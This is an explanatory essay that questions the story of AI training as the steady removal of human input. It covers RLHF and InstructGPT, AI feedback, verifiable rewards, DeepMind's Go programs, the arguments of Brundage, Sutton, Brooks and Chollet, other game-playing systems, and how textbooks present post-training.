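# The story of AI training as the removal of humans: its origins, evidence, effects and rivals

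## What do people contribute when a language model is trained?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which *token* (a short word or a piece of one) should come next. Developers build one in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of which people wrote for reasons unrelated to AI. *Post-training* is all the later training that shapes how the model answers, reasons and acts. Developers have hired people to write, rank and grade for this second stage.

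Many accounts of post-training describe its short history as the gradual removal of people. In these accounts, people first wrote answers for models to copy, then only compared answers that models had written, then only wrote principles, and finally were replaced by automatic checks. The *removal narrative* is any account that orders training methods by how much human input each one removes and treats each reduction as progress. Whether such an account is right depends on what people do in each method.

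Two example requests make the methods easier to compare. One user asks what a ferritin level of 9 micrograms per litre means on a blood test. Another asks for the sum of all positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 7. The only correct sum is 735. The blood test result points to low iron stores, which have several possible causes, and there are many acceptable ways to explain this, as well as many bad explanations that read just as fluently.

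### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining alone produces a *base model*, which continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large base model from Meta prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Given the ferritin question, a base model might well produce three more patients' questions, because that is what comes next on many web pages.

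The most direct remedy is the *demonstration*, an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A doctor explains the ferritin result, and a teacher writes out the steps that lead to 735. The developer then continues training the model to predict these texts token by token, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning.

A *comparison* is easier to give than a written answer, because the person only has to look at two outputs and pick the better one. Many patients could tell which of two explanations is clearer without being able to write either. But a model in training may produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output a person would prefer, and use its score in place of the person's judgment. The main model then writes answers, receives scores, and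 shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. This trial-and-error procedure is reinforcement learning. It is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, when the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons.

The method in its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper about simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip or demonstrate one by controlling the robot.

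Saving human effort was already one of the stated aims. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But people had to keep judging as the system changed. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to play *Pong* in endless rallies, avoiding losing points but not scoring any.

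### InstructGPT, the reference case

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, set the standard method for training language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and two smaller versions of it. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps.

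In the first step, contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and 1,430 came from OpenAI customers. The total somewhat overstates the writing involved, because the researchers made several training items from a single instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it.

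The second step used about 33,000 prompts. For each one a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so these prompts yielded at least 200,000 comparisons, less any ties. (Some later summaries give 33,000 as the number of comparisons, which makes the human contribution look much smaller than it was.) The researchers then trained a reward model to minimise

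$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $K$ the number of outputs in the ranking, $y_w$ the output the contractor preferred in a given pair, $y_l$ the other output, and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss depends only on that difference, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Suppose a contractor prefers explanation A of the ferritin result to explanation B. If the reward model scores A two points higher, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores B two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises A's score relative to B's.

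The third step needed no new labels from people. The researchers took about 31,000 further customer prompts, had the model answer them, and used the reward model to score each answer, for a total of 256,000 answers. They subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its behaviour after the first step, because a model optimised too heavily for the score produces answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not. Although the method has "human feedback" in its name, the reward model did most of the judging, after being trained on a smaller number of human judgments.

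The contractors who compared the models' outputs preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

People supplied more than demonstrations and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions, revised them as the project went on, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. During training they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when an answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The exception did not apply to high-stakes subjects, such as medical advice. Under the final rules, then, contractors should rank a cheerful, slightly inaccurate account of the ferritin result below a drier,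 accurate one. Under the training rules, they might have ranked it higher. The paper describes the model as aligned to the preferences of the researchers as well as those of the contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Feedback from models and from checks

With *AI feedback*, a model replaces the person who compares answers. It reads two explanations of the ferritin result and a written principle, such as that an answer should not offer false reassurance, and picks the explanation that fits the principle better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this method for harmlessness, with about ten principles, but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Much of the method's appeal is its low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments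 are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but repeat the same bias in every label.

A related technique uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. For the blood test, it might list points for saying that iron stores are low, naming common causes and suggesting a conversation with a doctor. A person or a model can write the rubric, and a model usually does the grading.

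A *verifiable reward* comes from a check: a matching answer, a passed test or an accepted proof. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a fully open training recipe, named the technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries the sum, a short program looks for 735, and only a correct answer earns a reward. The rest of the procedure hardly changes. In the notation of *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, the model maximises

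$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is now simply 1 or 0, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty. The difference lies in where $r$ comes from, and for the ferritin question no such check exists: a program could look for the words "low iron", but a poor explanation can contain them as easily as a good one.

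In *self-play*, a system learns by playing games against itself or setting itself tasks. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017, with the rules of the game determining who had won. A language model can do something similar in mathematics by inventing variations on a sum and attempting them, provided that a reliable procedure can work out the answers. There is no equivalent way to determine whether a model has succeeded in explaining a blood test.

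Developers usually combine these methods. By Lambert's count, *Tülu 3* used about a million instruction examples, most of them from other models, along with about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model without demonstrations. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company collected thousands of conversational examples for the full version, partly because the experimental model's writing was hard to read.

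### Five kinds of human input

People contribute five kinds of things in these methods: demonstrations, comparisons, criteria, problems with answers, and decisions. The first two are familiar. *Criteria* are statements of what makes an answer good, and can be labelling instructions, principles, rubrics or the rule a check uses to pass an answer. *Problems with answers* are questions supplied with something to check a response against, such as the sum with its answer, 735, or a programming task with its tests. *Decisions* are choices about what to train for, which data to use and when to stop.

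| Method | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Criteria | Problems with answers | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes, as instructions to writers | Not needed | Yes |
| RLHF | Usually, for the starting model | Yes | Yes, as instructions to labellers | Not needed | Yes |
| AI feedback | Sometimes, for the starting model | Some or none | Yes, as principles or rubrics | Not needed | Yes |
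| Verifiable rewards | Sometimes, for the starting model | No | Yes, as the rule for passing | Yes | Yes |
| Self-play | Not needed | No | Yes, as the rules of the game | No, the system makes its own | Yes |

Demonstrations and comparisons appear less often towards the bottom of the table, which is the pattern the removal narrative describes. Criteria and decisions appear in every row. Problems with answers follow the opposite trend, because verifiable rewards require them and the older methods did not. The table records only whether an input is present, so a "yes" can stand for ten sentences or for a year of work by hundreds of specialists. It also leaves out the pretraining text, which people wrote for other purposes and which every language model in these examples depends on.

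### Three claims in one story

In *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a lecture for a Georgia Tech course, Park (2026) gives a compact version of the narrative. Park describes the quality of demonstrations as a hard ceiling on a model that imitates them, presents AI feedback as a replacement for human labellers, and lists "No human annotation needed" among the advantages of verifiable rewards. The last claim is accurate for grading, since nobody has to read the model's attempts at the sum, but a person or an earlier program still had to supply the problem and its answer, 735.

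Accounts like this one run together three claims that can be true or false separately, and the later questions test them one by one.

The *descriptive claim* is that human input has fallen. Whether it is true may depend on which of the five kinds of input are counted, and on whether they are measured as an amount or a share. If a developer pays twice as many experts as before while its models generate a hundred times as much training data, the amount of human input has risen but its share has fallen.

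The *causal claim* is that models became more capable because human input fell. The order of events doesn't establish this, because developers also used far more computing power for post-training in the same years. A proper test would change the human input and hold everything else fixed. InstructGPT comes fairly close to such a test, and its gain came from adding human input. People preferred the outputs of a small model trained on human demonstrations and comparisons to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. However, judging by human preference favours a model trained on human preferences, and the result is limited evidence about mathematics.

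The *evaluative claim* is that the fall in human input is itself progress. This does not follow from the other two claims, because it depends on what the people were there to do. If contractors were only a slow and expensive way to find out that 735 is correct, nothing is lost by removing them. But people also decide whether an explanation of a blood test may trade some accuracy for reassurance, and a patient could reasonably want a person to keep making that decision even if the model's explanations were better than a doctor's.

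## Where did the idea come from that less human input means more progress?

Researchers were ranking AI systems by how little they took from people before anyone trained a chatbot. The best-known picture of that ranking is a chart in *MuZero*, a blog post for the AI laboratory DeepMind (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020). It shows four of the laboratory's game-playing programs in sequence: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaGo played only Go, and its developers had to provide human data, domain knowledge and the rules of the game. The later programs played more games with less provided, until MuZero played Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Atari video games without any of the three.

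The technical papers behind the chart record what human input the researchers kept as well as what they removed. These details help readers examine whether the programs became more capable because people stepped back, as the chart can easily suggest.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the human move correctly 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. A copy of it was then improved through self-play until it won more than 80% of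 its games against the original. The paper's Go program, AlphaGo, combined networks like these with a search through possible continuations, and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

So even the first program in the chart learned partly by playing itself. It also depended on human games in a way its developers had not expected. The network that imitated people worked better inside the search than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the other network to concentrate on a single best move.

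AlphaGo Zero dispensed with the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random settings that played random moves. For each position $s$ the network produces a set of move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, its estimate of who will win, on a scale from −1 to 1. A search then explores 1,600 simulated continuations and produces a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

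$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the player goes on to win, the term is 0.64 when the network had put the value at 0.2, and 0.01 when it had put it at 0.9. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. Both targets, $z$ and $\pi$, come from the rules and the search, so nobody has to show the program a good move. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets.

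After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They described superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that systems built on reinforcement learning could do much better than those relying on human expertise.

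The 100–0 score is poor evidence for that explanation, because the developers had changed several things besides the data. In a separate experiment on network design, two changes each added around 600 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the new algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and the final AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, at 5,185. Of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 came while human data was still in use, so most of the improvement had other causes. AlphaGo Zero was still the stronger program, beating AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

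The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. This is good evidence against stopping at imitation, though AlphaGo's developers had not stopped there.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They removed features that suited only Go, such as the use of rotated and reflected boards as extra training data, and kept nearly all the settings the same for the three games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. In matches of 100 games, it lost none to Stockfish, a leading chess program, and eight to Elmo, a leading shogi program. Stockfish's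 developers had spent years building chess knowledge into it, including rules for pawn structure and king safety.

The training method worked on the growing list of games in the chart, but no single trained program played all of them. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. People also had to describe each game to the system. For chess, the researchers represented a move as a starting square plus one of 73 options: 56 queen-style moves, eight knight moves and nine special pawn promotions.

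The last item to disappear from the chart was the rules. AlphaZero's search used them to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a neural network's predictions. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and then applies a learned function:

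$$r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

MuZero learns a function that takes the previous hidden state $s^{k-1}$ and a possible action $a^k$, and predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$. The program can plan several moves ahead without a simulator by applying this function repeatedly. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. Each Atari training run used 20 billion frames of play, which would take more than ten years at normal speed.

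However, a program that implemented the rules was still running during training. It supplied MuZero with the legal moves in the actual position, the next position and the result. A person could learn chess in the same way on a computer that blocks illegal moves and shows who won. The researchers also relied on their own knowledge of the rules about draws when they gave the chess network the last 100 positions, instead of the eight that AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly.

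| Program | What the developers removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Nothing, as the starting point | Human games, handcrafted features, rules, network design |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and handcrafted features | Rules, scoring, symmetries of the board, network design |
| AlphaZero | Features that suited only Go | Rules, an encoding of each game's positions and moves, network design |
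| MuZero | Rules inside the search | A working copy of each game, legal moves, rewards, network design |

In the terms used for language models, human demonstrations appear only in the first row, but human criteria and decisions remain in every row, because people chose the games, whose rules define winning. Having that definition helps the learner a great deal, and providing it took unusually little work because the inventors of Go and chess had decided long ago what counts as a win.

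### Brundage's rule and its conditions

A general version of the idea was in print before AlphaGo. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, a paper on measuring and forecasting the field, Brundage (2015) proposed that human input to an algorithm's performance is "inversely proportional to the AI progress demonstrated". His example was DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or pointing out the important objects on the screen. Brundage remarked that the proposal fitted common narratives about AI progress, so the idea was evidently already familiar.

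Suppose two systems each solve 80 of 100 school arithmetic problems. Teachers wrote 10,000 worked solutions to train system A, and an engineer tuned it for this test. System B learned from 100 worked solutions and ran on its standard settings. Under Brundage's proposal, B demonstrates more progress, which seems right because B's developers could probably prepare it for a new subject in a few days, while A's would need another 10,000 solutions. Read literally, "inversely proportional" would mean that B demonstrates about 100 times as much progress, and that a system with no human input demonstrates an infinite amount. Brundage gave no units for human input, and the rule works better as a ranking than as a formula.

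Brundage limited the rule to cases where other things are equal. If A solves 95 problems and B solves 80, the rule doesn't apply, because A's extra help improved its performance. It also doesn't apply if B used 50 times as much computing power. Brundage also noted that more human input can accompany more progress when it lets people and machines achieve more as a team.

The second condition is that counting less human input as progress does not make human interaction with a system bad. Suppose system A shows each step so that a teacher can find and correct a mistake, while system B prints only the answer. A school might reasonably prefer A even though B is the more impressive research. Brundage mentioned transparency and interactivity as features that benefit society and also require new algorithms.

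The AlphaGo sequence only partly meets the first condition. AlphaGo Zero performed better than AlphaGo Lee with less human input, which makes it more impressive by any version of the rule, but the algorithms, network designs and amounts of training also changed between programs. Brundage had also proposed a way to judge a finished demonstration. Whether developers should remove human input to build a better system is a separate question.

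### The Bitter Lesson and two other arguments

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, March 2019) is the essay people cite most often on the separate question of whether AI methods should rely on human knowledge. It draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

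Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation. Over a single project, the available computing power is roughly fixed, so researchers improve their systems by adding what they know about chess, speech or vision. This helps at once and satisfies the researchers. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and the added knowledge hinders progress because it makes the system more complicated and harder to scale. Sutton's main examples are the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, the later success of search and self-play in Go, and speech recognition, where statistical methods replaced hand-built models of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think" fails over time.

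Sutton's 2019 argument is against built-in knowledge, which is different from human data. In his speech recognition example, he counts "huge training sets" among the strengths of the winning side, and those sets consist largely of transcribed recordings of people talking. A language model that learns from a vast collection of human writing, without any hand-coded grammar, fits the argument rather well. A line near the end points further, calling for agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. In 2025 Silver and Sutton extended the argument to human data in an essay that The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents as building on *The Bitter Lesson*. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

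In post-training, whether a change counts as progress can depend on which kind of human input one is trying to remove. *Constitutional AI* replaced many human comparisons with written principles. In the removal narrative this is a step forward, because people supplied less data, but on a strict reading of *The Bitter Lesson* it could be a step back, because the researchers wrote down their own theory of a harmless answer when they might have let a model learn one from many human judgments.

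The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the celebrated learning systems had only moved the human work elsewhere. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the network and the training procedure, and they label the training images, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly. He called it "sleight of hand" to describe all this as AI succeeding without humans, and argued that an honest comparison would count everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

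Brooks is right that the human work has moved, and Sutton partly concedes this when he notes that modern vision systems keep convolution (the design feature Brooks had in mind) and certain invariances. But moving work can also reduce it. A rule about pawn structure is useful only in chess, whereas the design of AlphaZero's network served three games with few changes. Labels are much harder to reuse, since a new task usually needs new ones. So it makes sense to ask how often developers can reuse any human contribution. Brooks also predicted that slowing improvements in computer chips would make Sutton's approach impractical, but the growth of AI since 2019 has not supported that prediction.

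Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough prior knowledge or training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess. A program's skill at chess may not be evidence that it can learn anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the new tasks. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

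Chollet counts human examples among the things that can produce skill, but this doesn't necessarily support the removal narrative, because the games a program plays against itself are experience too. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million that AlphaZero played against itself. By Chollet's measure, a system that gives up a modest number of human games and plays millions of its own may have become less efficient, even if it ends up stronger.

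These arguments are about three different things. AlphaGo Zero is mainly evidence about data, specifically whether a program can learn Go without human examples. *The Bitter Lesson* is about built-in knowledge. Brundage and Chollet asked how to measure progress and what an impressive score proves. The removal narrative merges these arguments into one rule, that less human input of any kind is better. None of the three authors proposed that rule, and Brundage explicitly warned against part of it.

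### Games outside the chart

Each of these four programs grew out of the one before, so DeepMind had good reason to chart them together. But other game-playing systems from the same years give a different impression.

AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played *StarCraft II*, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. That alone produced a player better than 84% of ranked human players. They then trained a league of agents against one another for 44 days, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Throughout this second stage, the researchers still used human games, penalising agents for straying too far from human behaviour and rewarding some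 of them for following strategies taken from those games. When they repeated the training without human data, the agents were far weaker.

The difficulty was exploration. A player has an enormous number of possible actions at every moment, and a sensible plan may take thousands of steps to bring any benefit. An agent that starts at random almost never finds such a plan, so the agents learned where to look from human games.

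In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and nobody gets far without the cooperation of others. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data for a version in which players cannot talk. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant, but in the full seven-player game it learned to play in a way that was incompatible with agents trained on human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman performance in the full game.

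A year later Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, put human data back. Each player $i$ in the new system maximised

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score when everyone follows the strategies $\pi$, $\tau_i$ is a model of how people play, and $\lambda$ weights a penalty for departing from it, as in RLHF. The researchers entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. For the full game, with negotiation in ordinary language, Meta's researchers trained an agent called Cicero on human games and messages. Over 40 games in an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the average of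 the human players.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied pure cooperation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves, while others trained with a model the researchers had built from recordings of people playing. In five kitchen layouts, the agents trained with their own copies scored very well with those copies but much worse with partners that behaved like people. In a study with 60 human participants, the agents trained with the human model did better overall.

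Strouse and colleagues later complicated this lesson in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained an agent with a varied collection of self-taught partners, including early versions that still played badly. In the same cooking game, it scored higher with people than an agent trained with a model of human play, and the participants preferred it. So developers can sometimes replace recordings of people with a variety of artificial partners, though the researchers still needed human participants to test the agent.

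Even in Go, self-play left weaknesses that opponents could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, a freely available Go program that had reached superhuman strength through self-play. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they were not good at Go. Their most effective trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and found that newly trained attackers could defeat each one.

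This shows that a program can beat strong opponents and still have a serious weakness. The weakness was found because people decided to search for it, and the chart leaves out that kind of human input. The result doesn't show that training on human games would have made KataGo safer, because the researchers did not compare it with an otherwise identical program trained on those games.

KataGo also shows how useful built-in knowledge can be. Its creator, David Wu, reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that it used 50 times less computation than comparable methods. General improvements produced much of the reduction, but some of it came from techniques specific to Go. This fits Sutton's argument that such knowledge helps in the short term, which may matter most to someone without DeepMind's budget.

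### When did human data help?

In *StarCraft II*, human data was a shortcut. The rules already defined winning, so an agent with enough computing power or a better way to explore might have found good strategies by itself. DORA's success at two-player Diplomacy, where a player has an enormous number of possible moves each turn, makes this more plausible. For problems whose rules define success, the idea that less human input means more progress may well be right in the long run.

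In cooperative games, human data can supply information that the rules do not contain. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow corridor. If both step to their own left or both to their own right, they pass and each earns a point. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. Two copies of one agent will settle on a side and score perfectly. But if they settle on left, the agent will score zero in a kitchen where everyone keeps right, and more practice with its copy will only reinforce the habit. It has to learn what people in that kitchen do, either from data beforehand or by adapting once it arrives, as Strouse and colleagues' agent could.

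Go and chess are different because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so a learner doesn't need to know who the opponent will be. Self-play can in principle approach that strategy without any knowledge of people, although KataGo's defeats show that a superhuman program can still be far from it.

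The two example requests for a language model fall on opposite sides of this line. The sum is 735 whoever asks, but the quality of an explanation of the ferritin result depends partly on what the patient reading it already knows and is worried about. A model that practised only on explanations it found clear itself would have the same problem as the cook who always steps left.

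## How do textbooks, courses and explainers tell the history of post-training?

Most people learn how developers train language models from a textbook, lecture slides or an online explainer. These texts have to introduce the methods in some order, and a reader can easily take that order for a history in which each method made the previous one unnecessary. This section compares nine teaching texts to see how many present the history that way.

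Three of the nine involve Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind *Tülu 3*: the online version of his textbook (the RLHF Book), a lecture and a set of course slides. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) is a short overview for a meeting in Quito. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) compares the training procedures of models released since 2022. Two more are drafts of a standard university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The first (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) has a chapter on post-training, and the next year's draft (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) covers the subject again in its opening chapter.

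The sixth text is Park's Georgia Tech lecture, and the seventh is the slide deck for Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*. The eighth is *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey for researchers by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), who reviewed dozens of methods and have updated the paper since. The last is Sharon Zhou's explainer for working programmers, published by O'Reilly.

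These texts are useful to compare because they are recent, available online and written for different audiences, but they are not a representative sample. All are in English and most come from the United States. They are also not independent, since the Calvin slides list Lambert's book as further reading.

The table gives answers to four questions about each text. In the Calvin slides, a "rollout" is one complete attempt at an answer by the model.

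| Text | Do the methods replace one another? | What drives the changes? | Is the remaining human work named? | Are people absent at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, RLHF Book | No, "three optimization methods" | Goals that are hard to specify; cost | Yes, with chapters on preference data | No, it returns to "human values and objectives" |
| Lambert, Quito lecture | Partly, in yearly phases | "far more compute across all the stages" | Briefly | No, human preferences "haven't gone away" |
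| Lambert and Timbers | No, but the combinations change | "RL got expensive and conflict-prone" | Only for InstructGPT | Mostly |
| Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 | No, "3 levels of training" | Writing data is "time consuming and costly" | Yes, including "3000 fluent speakers" | No |
| Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 | No, "four stages of training" | Failures left by the previous stage | Yes, judges are "humans (or LLMs)" | Only in the last training stage |
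| Park | Mostly, "Replace human labelers entirely" | A "hard ceiling"; cost | Partly, "trained contractors" | In the methods, but not in the open problems |
| Calvin University | Mostly, "Instead of human ratings, use a verifier" | Ratings are "Slow, expensive, inconsistent" | Yes, "Humans write the principles once" | Mostly, "No human in the per-rollout loop" |
| Wang and colleagues | No, one formula covers them all | Cost; "a stronger training signal" | Yes, in places | Only in one group of methods |
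| Zhou | No, "Neither alone is sufficient" | Cost, scale and usability | Yes, "hire skilled people" | No |

Only Park and the Calvin slides mostly present the history as a series of replacements. The removal narrative is therefore less common in this group than readers might expect from its familiarity, but the group includes two widely read textbooks and a popular explainer, which could easily be better than the average blog post.

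### Stages, tools and formulas

Lambert's RLHF Book is the clearest alternative, presenting post-training as a single process that uses three methods for different purposes. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, preference tuning shapes style and qualities that are hard to measure, and verifiable rewards improve performance on tasks where answers can be checked. Lambert writes that RLHF is now one part of post-training and that other methods emerged to complement it. A developer following this account would use demonstrations to get the model to answer the ferritin question at all, comparisons to make the explanation clear and considerate, and a check to improve its arithmetic.

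Other courses divide the work similarly. *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (Heintz, 2026), a lecture at Linköping University, recommends preference training for general quality and safety, and "Targeted RL where you have strong rewards". *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026) lists RLHF and verifiable rewards side by side as common methods.

The word "stage" causes some of the confusion. In a single chapter, Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in the history of their field and four stages in training a model. A historical stage ends when researchers move on, as most did in the 1960s when they abandoned early statistical and neural methods for hand-built symbolic ones, whereas every model goes through all four training stages: pretraining, instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A student who remembers only a row of boxes joined by arrows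 could easily mix the two up. The textbook's 2025 chapter listed three levels of training, and the next year's draft added verifiable rewards as a fourth without dropping the others.

Wang and colleagues use the word "evolution" in a section heading and then show that the methods are versions of one formula. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the update to the model's parameters is always proportional to

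$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t\, g_t$$

averaged over many answers. Here $g_t$ is the change to the parameters that would make token $t$ more likely. The coefficient $c_t$ sets how strongly to make that change, and in which direction. When a teacher writes out the steps to 735, supervised fine-tuning gives every token a coefficient of 1. If the model writes its own answers and the developer keeps only the correct ones, the coefficient is 1 for an answer of 735 and 0 for an answer of 728. A popular reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting, if one answer in four is correct, its coefficient is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58, so the model also learns what to avoid.

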